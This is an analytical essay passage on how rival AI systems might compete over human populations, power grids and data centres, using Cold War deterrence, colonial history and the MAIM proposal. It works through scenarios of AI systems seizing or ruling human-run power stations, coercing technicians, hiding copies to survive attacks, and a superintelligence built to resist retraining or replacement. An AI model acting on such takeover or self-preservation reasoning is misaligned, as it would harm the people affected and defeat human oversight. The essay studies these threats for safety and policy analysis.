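### Populations outside any guarantee

A rival might also attack people directly, to take what they have or to hurt an opponent that depends on them. Extended deterrence, the promise to retaliate for an attack on someone else, is supposed to prevent this. The promise is hard to believe because, after an attack, the protector would have to risk its own core to keep it. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked President Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris.

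In the earlier illustration, a rival that is ruined loses 1,000. If defending a population gave the protector a 20% chance of ruin, its expected loss would be 200. The promise is believable only if the protector values the population, together with its own reputation for keeping its word, at more than 200.

Kempkey and colleagues cite the political scientist Paul Huth's study of 58 cases in which great powers had committed to defending allies. In 24 of them (41.4%), the commitment failed to stop the adversary from escalating. This is not the failure rate of guarantees in general, because Huth studied cases in which someone had already threatened an attack, which excludes guarantees strong enough to prevent any threat. Many of his cases also predate nuclear weapons.

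Protectors try to make their promises more believable by stationing forces where any attack would hit them. The American, British and French troops in West Berlin could not have held the city against the Soviet army. But an invasion would have killed many of them, and their governments would almost certainly have had to respond.

Stationing troops in a region doesn't always deter an attack on it. Russia had about 2,000 peacekeepers in Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region of Azerbaijan, when Azerbaijan attacked it in September 2023. Several of the peacekeepers died, Azerbaijan apologised, and Russia did not respond with force. More than 100,000 Armenians, nearly the whole population, fled. Russia's defence treaty covered Armenia but not this region. Even so, Kempkey and colleagues think Russia's war in Ukraine had made its commitment look weaker and encouraged Azerbaijan to attack.

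An AI system could try to protect a city by putting computers there that it cannot do without. This would work only if losing them would seriously harm the system. If it could restore itself from copies elsewhere, its opponent might expect it to accept the loss. The computers would also give the opponent a reason to attack the city.

Even a believable guarantee does not cover losses too small for the protector to risk ruin over. A rival can exploit this by taking what it wants in small steps. Suppose a protector would fight over a loss of 10 but not over a loss of 5. A rival that takes 5 at a time can get all of a prize worth 100 in twenty steps, unless the protector decides at some point to resist. The protector would then have to risk a war over a step no bigger than those it had let pass.

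In the South China Sea, the Philippines keeps a few marines on a rusting warship that it ran aground at Second Thomas Shoal in 1999. Chinese vessels have blocked, rammed and fired water cannon at the boats that supply them. In June 2024 a Filipino sailor lost a thumb in one of these clashes. The United States has a treaty to defend the Philippines. Kempkey and colleagues list the shoal among the places where a small incident could draw in a great power, though so far each incident there has been too small to do so.

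Some steps in a rivalry between AI systems might not look like attacks. A guarantee against invasion does not obviously cover buying a country's power stations one at a time, or campaigning to change its laws on who may own land.

If states still direct the AI systems, those without a guarantee could include what Forethought calls middle powers, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence by default, which would leave these countries far behind. They have some leverage, because the United States needs their chips, equipment and diplomatic support in its competition with China. Forethought therefore advises them to be willing to turn to China if the United States denies them access to its best AI.

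The plan relies on the same kind of leverage that the Haudenosaunee once had between two empires, and it would be risky for the same reason. Forethought warns that the middle powers' leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead. Its fallback is for them to insist, while they still can, on a superintelligence built to refuse to crush other countries. Unlike an ordinary promise of protection, this would not depend on a government's willingness to take risks for others when the time came. To be binding, the safeguard would have to hold even if the United States retrained the system, replaced it or attacked its data centres. Forethought admits that Americans might think this insane, since they would be permanently giving up power to an AI, and that outsiders would find it very hard to verify.

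Countries without a chip industry, nuclear weapons or large sums to invest have less to bargain with, and would probably be the first to go without protection. Others could lose the protection they have now. Kempkey and colleagues cite the Sahel, where military governments expelled French troops and turned to Russian paramilitaries. When the French left, nothing replaced the deterrent they had provided, and insurgents had more room to expand.

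If AI systems act for themselves, citizenship guarantees no one protection. A system might defend the technicians and power-station workers it relies on, or people it has learned to care about. Everyone else's safety would depend on rivals having no reason to attack them.

People whom no AI system has promised to protect might often be left alone. Many countries today have no great-power guarantee and are not under attack, usually because an attack would gain the attacker too little. Being unprotected makes people vulnerable, but a rival also needs something to gain from attacking them. This evidence comes from states, since no AI system has yet guaranteed anyone's safety or attacked a population that lacked a guarantee.

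### As AI systems come to need people less

As long as AI systems depend on human labour, people are worth recruiting, and a rival that mistreats its workers may lose them to the other side. It is uncertain how long this dependence will last. According to Lichtenberg, Petersson said at a business conference in June 2026 that AI could already run a vending business without people, and that it could replace them in perhaps two years at a company like Walmart and five in health care. He saw regulation and the unpredictability of the physical world as the main obstacles. His estimates are not strong evidence, because his company is known for AI-run businesses and its shop had sold far less than it spent on stock.

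People can't charge rival AI systems more than it would cost to replace them. If a robot can do a job for $40 an hour, two rivals bidding for the same worker might pay up to $40. If better robots cut that cost to $2, neither will pay more than $2, however fiercely they compete. People could therefore lose their bargaining power while both rivals remain, unlike the Haudenosaunee, who lost theirs when one of the two empires left.

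AI systems may depend on people for some things longer than for others. Better robots would replace people who carry boxes, but people who sign contracts would stay useful until the law let AI systems own property or the systems could ignore the law. Persuading voters and officials would be worthwhile only while their decisions mattered. As each need disappears, people are less likely to be drawn into a conflict as proxies, but they also have less to offer in return for protection. Their land and power stations could stay valuable even after their labour lost its value.

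The rivals are also unlikely to stop needing people at the same time. Suppose one system has replaced its human technicians with robots while its opponent still relies on people. The first could slow its opponent down without attacking its computers, by bribing its technicians, frightening them or keeping them from getting to work. When both systems relied on people, each had reason to fear the same treatment in return. The first system no longer has that fear, so its opponent's technicians are in more danger than before.

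## Do AI systems have a periphery, and would contesting it pay?

Competing over people is safer for rival AI systems than attacking each other's computers only if the people and the computers are in different places. Colonial powers usually had this separation, because an ocean lay between their capitals and most of the places they fought over. But an AI system's data centre may draw its electricity through the same substation as the houses nearby, so an attack on the houses' power supply could also shut down the data centre.

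Under the illustrative rule, a contest is worthwhile if sV − c > qL. The separation between people and computers affects q, the chance of escalation to ruin. What people own affects V, the value of the prize, and how well they can resist affects c, the cost of getting it.

### War at sea and war on land

*The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox* (Hiim and Tunsjø, 2025) uses Snyder's argument to conclude that a limited conventional war is more likely in maritime East Asia today than a land war was in Cold War Europe. It also concludes that such a war might escalate to a limited nuclear war.

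*The Geography of a U.S.-China War*, Hiim and Tunsjø's summary of the same argument, describes Central Europe as a compact region crowded with cities and military targets. NATO would have needed hundreds of battlefield nuclear weapons to stop a significant share of the Soviet Union's 20,000 tanks, and a million people or more might have died. Nobody could have kept such a war small. Soviet control of Europe would also have been a disaster for the United States, so the American promise to fight was believable.

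Taiwan is surrounded by water, so China and the United States could confine a war to the island and the sea and sky nearby without an explicit agreement. Some of the main targets, such as warships, are far from any city. The United States has no troops on Taiwan whose deaths would force it to respond, and losing the island would not threaten its survival. Chinese leaders might therefore expect the Americans to stay out, or to fight cautiously. In the inequality, the water lowers q, and the low American stakes also raise s, China's chance of success.

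No war has tested this forecast. Hiim and Tunsjø accept that both governments would face hard choices about targets on the Chinese mainland and about American bases in Japan and Guam. The Korean War also suggests that water is not essential to containing a war, since Chinese and American armies fought on land there for almost three years and the ground war never left the peninsula. Whether both sides recognise a boundary may matter more than whether it lies at sea or on land. Taiwan is also not peripheral to China, whose leaders regard it as a breakaway province.

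A war that is easy to contain may also be hard to end. In SMU's *Could the U.S. and China end up in a terrible war*, the political scientist Joshua Rovner says that Sparta dominated the land and Athens the sea, which led to years of costly, indecisive campaigns. He thinks the United States and China could likewise each retreat safely after early defeats, but Taiwan's 23 million people would have nowhere to retreat to.

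Rivals also have to be able to reach a periphery. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) associate naval power with a higher risk of a state starting disputes, and argue that navies let leaders intervene in distant places where their interests are more peripheral. But rivals can leave distant places alone. In *Another Long Peace?*, Tunsjø (2018) expected the contest in maritime East Asia to keep the United States and China so busy that they would take part in fewer proxy wars elsewhere.

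A place counts as a periphery here only if it is separable from the core. Rivals must be able to fight over it without damaging either side's core, and each must be able to see that the other is not coming closer to its core.

### Grids, cities and copies

Many people who live near data centres cannot be separated from them. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), data centres tend to cluster near urban areas. Ember's *Grids for data centres* estimates that in 2023 data centres used nearly 80% of Dublin's electricity, and between 33% and 42% of the electricity in Frankfurt, London and Amsterdam. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, puts their share at around 60% in Santa Clara, California.

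Disturbances spread quickly through a shared power grid. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) warns computer scientists that how they schedule computing jobs now affects the grid within milliseconds. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an AI data centre's demand can repeatedly swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. An attack that suddenly cut off a large data centre could therefore disturb the supply to homes and hospitals on the same grid.

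A war has already shown how much people depend on data centres. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region. The American military also uses Amazon's cloud, partly to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for intelligence work. An Iranian news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out what role such centres play in supporting the enemy's military. Nobody has established whether the strikes disrupted any military computing.

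A rival could also exploit the connection without damaging anything. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which is about states using AI, predicts that they will run influence operations to feed local anger at data centres and the power and water projects that serve them. Residents would then be useful to the rival because they live next to infrastructure its opponent needs.

Supply chains connect people and computers over longer distances. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Water separates the island from China and the United States, but every AI system that needs new chips depends on its factories and on the people who run them. A war confined to Taiwan could still damage the core of every rival.

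Copies make the boundary harder to find. A government's capital is in a known place, but an AI system might keep copies of itself in data centres in twenty countries. An opponent could not be sure that any given city held no copy, so it would have trouble judging q. Alternatively, if each copy mattered little, rivals might treat each data centre as peripheral, along with the people around it.

Copies also fail together if they are too close to one another. Amazon divides each cloud region into zones so that a fault in one does not stop the others, but *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that two of the three zones in the UAE region went offline. An AI system with another copy abroad could have kept running there, but that would not have helped people in Dubai who needed their bank.

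### When a shared grid protects people

Suppose one AI system could gain 3 by disabling a town's power supply, before counting the risk of escalation. If the town shares its grid with a rival's data centre, the rival may think its core is under attack. If the probability of ruin, q, is 0.05 and the loss from ruin is 1,000, the attacker's expected loss is 50, so it leaves the town alone. If the rival moves its computers to a separate power supply, q might fall to 0.001. The expected loss would then be 1, which is less than the gain of 3, so the attacker would have reason to go ahead.

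The same connection endangers the town if deterrence fails, because an attack on the data centre would also hit the residents. A rival that placed no value on people would not spare a data centre just because it was in a city.

Which danger is greater depends on how often each kind of attack happens and how many people it kills. In an invented example, a town on a shared grid faces a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack on the data centre that kills 10,000 people. A town on a separate grid avoids that risk but faces a one-in-ten chance each year of a raid that kills 50. The first town averages ten deaths a year and the second averages five. If each raid killed 200 people, the separate grid would be more dangerous.

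In *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes mutual assured AI malfunction, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage a rival's dangerous AI projects. Their ladder of escalation includes cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres or the power plants that serve them. They therefore advise governments to build large data centres in remote areas, as the superpowers did with missile silos, to keep cities out of the crossfire. This makes sense for the danger they have in mind, an attack on the computers. But if the main danger is an attack on people by a rival that is afraid to attack the computers, moving the computers away from people removes one of the rival's reasons for restraint.

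Some separation is under way for commercial reasons. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* says that connecting a data centre to the American grid can take up to seven years, and that developers plan to build separate power supplies for 46 data centres, which make up about 30% of planned US capacity. Marshall (2026) reports in *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* that developers are trying lorry-mounted gas generators and turbines from cruise ships.

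Much of this capacity does not exist yet. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) counts 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power operating worldwide and 114 gigawatts planned. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts to supply data centres by 2030 and finds that most operators prefer the grid. A data centre with its own gas turbines may also share a pipeline with homes heated by gas, so leaving the electricity grid does not fully separate it from its neighbours.

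### Deserts, oceans and space

Rival AI systems might prefer peripheries with few people in them. The usual argument for this compares the energy that people use with the energy in sunlight. The world's energy supply is around 630 exajoules a year, an average of about 20 terawatts, including the energy in fuel that engines and power stations lose as waste heat. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 1,361 watts per square metre, and Earth intercepts it over a disc of about 127.5 million square kilometres. Earth therefore receives about 174,000 terawatts, or 8,700 times what people use.

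That ratio greatly overstates how much room there is. About half of the sunlight never reaches the ground, and most of the rest falls on the sea. A solar farm in a sunny desert produces roughly 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over the year and allowing for nights, clouds, gaps between panels and losses in the panels. Matching the 20 terawatts that people use would take two million square kilometres, a little over a fifth of the Sahara. Covering all of Earth's land at the same yield would produce about 1,500 terawatts, 75 times present human use. An AI system that started at the human level of consumption and kept doubling it would need all of that land after about six doublings, and would have displaced everyone living there by then.

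Until then, deserts would be attractive, but people live in them, including a few million in the Sahara. Colonial governments often classed land as unused when its inhabitants moved about with their herds, and a rival AI system could make the same mistake or simply disregard them. A desert is also a poor place to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites could easily observe an American superintelligence project in a desert compound, and that an opponent could attack it before it was finished. Once a system put its main computers in a desert, that desert would be part of its core.

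Oceans have far fewer inhabitants. Microsoft showed that servers can run on the seabed by operating a sealed container of them off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, although it has not turned this into a commercial product. But rivals cannot treat the whole ocean as empty. Kahn reports that seventeen cables through the Red Sea carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. Fighting near them could disconnect people and AI systems outside the dispute.

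Space has the most energy by far. The Sun emits about two billion times as much as Earth intercepts, so a system that expected to grow for a long time would have reason to seek energy there. But a fight over space near Earth would be hard to contain. When Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a test in 2021, it created more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris, and the crew of the International Space Station had to take shelter. Rivals with satellites in similar orbits would endanger their own by attacking each other's.

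All three alternatives also require equipment that someone must first make on Earth, so existing infrastructure could still be worth contesting while nearly all the sunlight goes unused. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA, an average of about 55 gigawatts. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* put their share of the world's electricity in 2024 at about 1.5%, which implies that the existing grid delivers about 3,200 gigawatts. A system that gained control of a tenth of that could have nearly six times as much power as all data centres use now, without building any power stations.

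Building takes time even for those who can pay. A data centre takes one or two years, but power lines and plants usually take much longer. The IEA reports that gas turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025 and expects a shortage of memory for AI chips to last at least until the end of 2027. More capable AI systems might shorten these delays but probably wouldn't eliminate them.

Suppose two systems can each double in size every two years once they have power. One takes over existing power stations at once, and the other spends four years building solar plants in the desert before it starts growing. The second will then remain a quarter of the size of the first, however much sunlight is left to use. If that gap is enough to end the stalemate, the second system cannot safely spend those four years building.

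### What made conquest cheap, and what might make it cheap for AI systems

When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, he had about 500 soldiers with steel swords, guns and a few horses. By the siege of the Aztec capital in 1521, he also had tens of thousands of local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had long fought. Smallpox had reached the city the year before and killed the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out. The Spaniards could not have taken the city without their allies, whom Cortés did not have to feed, arm or bring from Spain.

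Disease could also make conquest deadly for the invaders. Between 1819 and 1836, nearly half of the British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone died each year, mostly of malaria and yellow fever. For a long time, such diseases kept European armies out of much of tropical Africa more effectively than African armies could.

Ruling was often even cheaper, because the people being ruled did most of the work and paid for it. In 1857 the East India Company's armies had at least five Indian soldiers for every European, and Indian taxes paid for them all. Later, about a thousand senior officials administered more than 200 million people in British India through Indian clerks, police and landlords.

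An AI system might have some of these advantages in a stronger form. No human disease can infect it, so it would never suffer the losses that disease caused Britain in Sierra Leone. It could find local allies by the methods already described, such as wages and persuasion. It might also need few intermediaries to watch people. If one copy could supervise a thousand people on a kilowatt of power, supervising all 8 billion would take 8 gigawatts, about a seventh of what data centres used in 2025. The kilowatt figure is a guess, and the system would still need police, soldiers or robots to enforce its orders.

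Taking people's infrastructure by force would also carry risks that colonial powers didn't face. Rebels who burned a plantation in India didn't cut off London's electricity, but technicians who sabotaged a substation in an occupied city might shut down the AI system's own computers. A modern power plant is also much easier to damage than a silver mine, and harder to run without the people who know it, so seizing it could destroy much of its value.

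Trade and neglect have drawbacks too. Trade requires little from an AI system when the parties can communicate, both keep their promises and the seller does not ask for much. The system loses little by ignoring people when they pose no threat and it can get what it needs elsewhere. It stands to lose much more if people might build a new competitor, or if a rival will use whatever the system leaves alone.

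### Seizing, ruling, trading or ignoring

Suppose an AI system wants a region's power stations. It could seize them and do without the staff, rule the region and make the staff work, buy the electricity, or ignore the region. The table applies sV − c − qL to each choice, using invented numbers. Force succeeds 80% of the time (s) and carries a 0.002 chance (q) of a ruinous war with a rival. The loss from that war (L) is 1,000, so the expected loss from war is always 2. Trade always succeeds, costs 6 and carries no risk of war. Only V and the cost of force change from row to row.

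| Situation | Seize | Rule | Trade | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People run the plants; force is expensive | 0.8 × 3 − 2 − 2 = −1.6 | 0.8 × 10 − 5 − 2 = 1 | 10 − 6 = **4** | 0 |
| People run the plants; force is cheap | 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 − 2 = −0.1 | 0.8 × 10 − 1 − 2 = **5** | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0 |
| Robots can run the plants; force is cheap | 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 − 2 = **5.5** | 0.8 × 10 − 1 − 2 = 5 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0 |
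| The system has a better supply elsewhere | 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 − 2 = −0.9 | 0.8 × 2 − 1 − 2 = −1.4 | 2 − 6 = −4 | **0** |

In the first row, the plants are worth 10 with their staff but only 3 without them. Controlling the region by force costs slightly less than buying the electricity (5 against 6), but force can fail and might start a ruinous war, so the system does better by trading. In the second row, weapons and surveillance have become cheap, so the system does better by forcing the staff to work. Once robots can run the plants, the staff add nothing, and the system does best by seizing the plants without the staff. When the system has a much better supply elsewhere, the plants are worth only 2 to it, and it leaves the region alone.

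People could sometimes avoid seizure by charging less. In the third row, a price below 4.5 would make trade more attractive than seizure. The owners would keep their plants, but only by selling cheaply to a buyer who could take them by force, which is close to paying tribute.

A shared grid can protect them without any discount. If the plants also supply a rival's data centre and q rises from 0.002 to 0.01, the expected loss from force is 10, and trade is the better option in each of the first three rows. In the third row, seizure is better than trade only when q is below 0.0035. The result therefore depends on a difference in q that a rival may not be able to measure, as with the small probabilities Jervis worried about.

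The table leaves out time. A system that can seize the plants today might still prefer to trade if it expects to need the owners' cooperation later, and one that trades today may switch to force once robots are good enough. The table also treats people as a single seller, but a rival could buy from some of them and use force on the rest.

### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

The argument for optimism based on equilibria between agents with conflicting goals draws on three patterns in biology. In mutualism, both sides benefit. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, and the wolves leave the young alone, probably because rodents are easier to catch when the monkeys are around. In avoidance, each side loses less by staying out of the other's way than by fighting, as people mostly do with jellyfish. Indifference is the most common pattern. People ignore most plankton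 and do not set out to harm them.

If this argument is right, AI systems would mostly treat people in one of these ways. An AI might find people worth keeping, as people do bees, for a service that would be troublesome to replace. A system that wanted rare orchids, for example, might hire people to gather them instead of building an army of robots. On the same argument, greater capability makes it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them or cooperate with them. Capability alone therefore does not show which the AI would choose, or that a more capable AI would be more dangerous.

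That last point is correct but incomplete, because the cost of trade includes the price paid to the seller. A stronger buyer can negotiate and keep accounts more cheaply, but it must still pay that price. Between the first and second rows of the table, the cost of ruling falls from 5 to 1, while the price of electricity stays at 6. Greater capability would favour trade only if it reduced the total cost of trade by more than it reduced the cost of force, or if it made the prize unnecessary.

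A count of living species also makes the biological record look more reassuring than it is, because it leaves out the species that people drove to extinction and includes many, such as most plankton, that people have never had reason to compete with. A better comparison for owners of power stations is the species that people hunted or whose land people wanted, which include the dodo and the aurochs, both extinct.

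A stable relationship can also be bad for the weaker side. Because people feed and breed chickens, more than 20 billion are alive at any time, far more than would exist in the wild. By numbers, this is one of the most successful partnerships in biology, but most of those birds live for a few weeks in crowded sheds. The optimistic argument counts even the relationship between people and mosquitoes as short of catastrophe, because mosquitoes survive as a group although people kill enormous numbers of them. A person living under AI rivals would care about more than whether humanity survived as a group.

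Rival AI systems could avoid fighting one another and still harm others, as the superpowers did in Afghanistan. Companies and criminal gangs, two of the human examples in the argument, often avoid ruinous fights by finding new markets or dividing existing ones, and these markets are made up of people.

Indifference can also displace people, as it has displaced rainforest species. Something similar already happens on a small scale with data centres. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) reports a link between limited electricity capacity in London and delays to new housing in areas where data centres compete for grid connections. The data centres' owners had no dispute with the people who would have lived in those homes, and probably never knew who they were.

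The effect on other users is not inevitable. The IEA notes that where a region has spare electricity, new demand can lower prices by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more customers. Governments can also refuse new data centres. Amsterdam and Dublin have both banned them because of strain on their grids, according to Agora Energiewende. Those bans work because the companies obey the law, but an indifferent AI system might have no reason to obey it unless a rival or the people themselves could punish it for disobeying.

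## Would AI systems fear escalation as nuclear powers did?

In every example so far, a rival loses 1,000 in a ruinous war (L in the illustrative inequality). That is reasonable for a nuclear state, because a nuclear war might have killed most of its people, including its leaders and their families. An AI system might lose only some data centres and restart from a copy elsewhere. It might also misjudge q, the chance that a contest escalates to ruin.

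An AI system fears escalation, in the sense used here, if it counts ruin as a large loss and acts accordingly. Such a system is deterred whether or not it feels anything.

### How the superpowers kept proxy wars limited

Kempkey and colleagues think the danger stayed high even though the superpowers never fought a direct war, and that the American and Soviet governments managed it, sometimes only barely. During the Cuban missile crisis, a rushed alert at a missile base in Montana left a single crew physically able, though not authorised, to launch nuclear missiles. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week, and someone had to assess each one before ruling out an attack.

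Kempkey and colleagues credit four things with restraining the superpowers. The two sides could communicate directly, through channels developed over decades of crises. Their leaders had hours rather than seconds to decide. The superpowers controlled their proxies only loosely, and each recognised the other's red lines.

One model of direct escalation multiplies four rates: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join them on opposite sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often attempts to calm the crisis fail. The absence of superpower wars could therefore mean there was little pressure to escalate, or that governments were good at relieving it.

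Suppose that one in five proxy wars creates serious pressure to escalate and that governments defuse 98% of those crises. Each proxy war then has a 0.4% chance of becoming a direct war, and the chance that none of fifty proxy wars does so is about 82%. If governments defuse only 90% of the crises, the risk per proxy war rises to 2%, and the chance of getting through fifty without a direct war falls to about 36%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a modest loss of skill in handling crises could make direct war much more likely, even if proxy wars became no more common.

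Kempkey and colleagues judge it "somewhat likely" that proxy escalation will make war between great powers more probable as AI advances, though perhaps only slightly. Autonomous weapons might hit the wrong target, and AI-generated falsehoods might make crises harder to calm. But AI could also improve early warning, and deniable proxies may continue to keep their patrons from fighting each other directly. Their judgement is about states using AI, so we cannot infer from it how independent AI systems would behave.

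### Which of these restraints AI systems would have

Of the nuclear powers' safeguards against escalation, communication should be the easiest for AI systems to match. Washington and Moscow set up a direct teleprinter line only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. Two AI systems could exchange long messages in seconds, although neither would have to believe them.

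An AI system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person could deliberate at length in the time a president takes to pick up the phone. But some facts take time to check, however fast the system thinks. If a transformer fails outside a data centre, the system may need to send someone to find out whether the cause was sabotage. If its opponent could disable the rest of its computers within a minute, it would have to decide before it found out. Johnson's fictional Taiwan crises illustrate this kind of danger.

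Whether an AI system had only loose control over its proxies would depend on who they were. Human proxies might give it some of the distance that Cold War patrons had from theirs. Copies of itself would give it much less, because a rival would have good reason to treat a copy's actions as the system's own.

AI systems would probably have the fewest mutually recognised red lines at first. The superpowers learned each other's limits over many years and through several frightening crises. AI systems that became powerful within a few months of each other would have no such shared history, although they could have read about other rivalries.

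### Copies and backups

A nuclear state can hide its missiles in submarines so that an enemy who strikes first still faces retaliation, which makes a nuclear balance more stable. But the submarines protect only the weapons, and the cities remain exposed. An AI system's backups could protect the system itself. If two rival AI systems each have hidden copies, either can retaliate after an attack, and neither has to fear that retaliation will destroy it.

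*Refining MAIM*, an essay from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, makes a related point about states that sabotage each other's AI projects. If a saboteur corrupts a model during training, the developers can go back to a version they saved before the damage and lose only some of their progress.

Ruin would still harm an AI system that had backups, because a stored copy can do nothing without computers to run on. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that developing the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and that powerful states could block the fragile supply chains for that hardware for months or years. A system that survived only as stored files might wait that long for new chips while its rivals kept growing. L might then be nearly as large as if the system had been erased.

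Copies also make a rival harder to destroy, because it can restore itself from any that are hidden. This might lower the chance of success in the illustrative attack on its core from 0.5 to 0.2, and the attack would then gain nothing on average even without retaliation. MIRI uses the standard distinction between deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make an attacker suffer, and deterrence by denial, which persuades it that the attack will fail. Copies weaken deterrence by punishment but strengthen deterrence by denial, so AI systems might be in a stalemate even if they didn't much fear each other.

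### Hidden strength and fast growth

Both sides also have to know that they are in a stalemate. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that humans and AI systems would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war. An AI system's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win. AI systems can also behave unpredictably in new situations, and there has never been a war between humans and AI systems.

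One AI system might understand another better than people can, especially if the two had similar training. But AI systems could find it harder to show their strength than the superpowers did. The Soviet Union could drive missiles through Red Square without making them less useful, whereas a system that proved it knew a flaw in its rival's software would help the rival fix it. Systems that relied on such flaws as weapons would have reason to hide them, and a system facing hidden weapons might wrongly believe it was winning.

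Fast growth in one side's power is dangerous even if both sides know exactly how strong they are. Goldstein calls this a commitment problem. A rising power can promise to treat a declining one well, but once it is much stronger it has little reason to keep the promise. The declining power may attack while it still has a chance. Goldstein gives the Israeli attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 as an example. He expects power to shift quickly and in jumps once AI systems help improve AI, and he cites work by the political scientist James Fearon suggesting that jumps are harder to bargain over than steady change.

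The inequality has so far been applied on the assumption that a rival that does nothing loses nothing. On that assumption, the illustrative attack on a rival's core loses 170 on average. Now suppose the slower-growing system expects its rival to become strong enough to ruin it, and an attack today would remove this danger. Waiting then loses more than 170 on average if the chance of later ruin is above 17%. A system that greatly fears ruin might therefore start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

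### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states make the threats, not AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government would be in danger if a rival state built a superintelligence, whether or not the rival kept control of it.

The government would first spy on the project to find its weak points. Hackers, or insiders acting under threat, could then secretly spoil the training so that the finished model performed badly. After that, the government could openly attack data centres or power plants and, as a last resort, threaten targets unrelated to AI. If all governments expect this response, none should think it can seize a monopoly.

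Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They hope it will hold for some years, until states can agree on inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the standoff is not meant to last for decades.

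The threat depends on seeing what a rival is doing, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments may not see enough. They can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms can matter as much and are much harder to spot. The essay cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because the company had needed far less money and hardware than its American competitors. Progress may also be too fast for spies to follow, and the work may be spread across many laboratories. Spying could itself raise tensions, since a government that learns how close its rival is may also learn how to catch up.

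Two kinds of mistake could follow. A government might see a rival buying chips for an ordinary cloud service, take it for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss the real project until too late. AI Frontiers describes how fear of missing a real project makes a mistaken attack more likely. Each side thinks it may be attacked if it looks close to success, so each is tempted to attack first.

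Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be a problem in any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopted MAIM. They argue that clearer warnings, inspections and graduated responses would make mistakes less likely than in a race without them. They also say that in most projections, a self-improving AI would take months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond.

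The first part of the reply defends MAIM against the charge that it causes the problem, but it does not show that states can see enough of each other's AI projects for the threat to work. According to MIRI, the plan is circular because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. The claim about timing is a forecast, and the scheme would be in serious trouble if the actual time were a few weeks.

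Even sabotage aimed at the right project may only slow it down. The MIRI essay describes tabletop exercises in which people acted out a crisis, and the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both projects slowed but neither stopped, though the author admits that the sample was small. Hendrycks and Khoja think delay is useful because a state that must protect its project has less to spend on research, and because it learns from each act of sabotage how seriously others take the danger.

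If rival AI systems held back each other's growth in this way, much of their conflict would take place inside their cores. Secretly slowing a rival's computers fits Snyder's idea of conflict at a lower level of violence. The periphery conjecture assumes that such conflict moves to people and their property, but the rivals might prefer to keep sabotaging each other. People would be safer in that case, but the sabotage could still include threatening technicians and attacking power stations.

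### Lines that both sides can recognise

Schelling argued that enemies can limit a war without negotiating by looking for focal points, choices that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to notice them. If several people must all name the same positive number without talking, most will choose 1. In war, a coastline or the difference between nuclear and ordinary explosives can be a focal point. "No nuclear weapons" is an easier rule to keep than "only small nuclear weapons", because the two sides don't have to agree on what counts as small.

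Goldstein models the choice as a game between two sides that can each hold back, fighting a limited war, or fight a total war. Each gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Suppose one side thinks the other will hold back with probability r. It expects 0.4r from holding back and 0.1 + 0.2r from total war, so it should hold back only if r is above one half. Both sides would prefer a limited war, and a focal point can make each confident enough that the other will hold back.

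Schelling thought that a limit works better when it applies to both sides. An army that spares enemy civilians can hope that the enemy will spare its own. Goldstein argues that humans and AI systems may lack such shared limits. AI systems might have no civilians, cities or territory of their own, so people would have nothing equivalent to spare in return. Biological weapons would not harm software, so a ban on them would restrain only the AI systems.

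Goldstein suggests creating the missing pairs. People could give AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, whose borders both sides would recognise. Or, following an idea of the physicist Leo Szilard, they could publish a list that matched each human city with a group of computers, so that an attack on one would lead to the loss of the other. Both plans depend on people still being able to hurt AI systems badly, as they can in the wars Goldstein discusses, which involve systems of roughly human-level power. If people lost this ability, the list would not deter AI systems from attacking.

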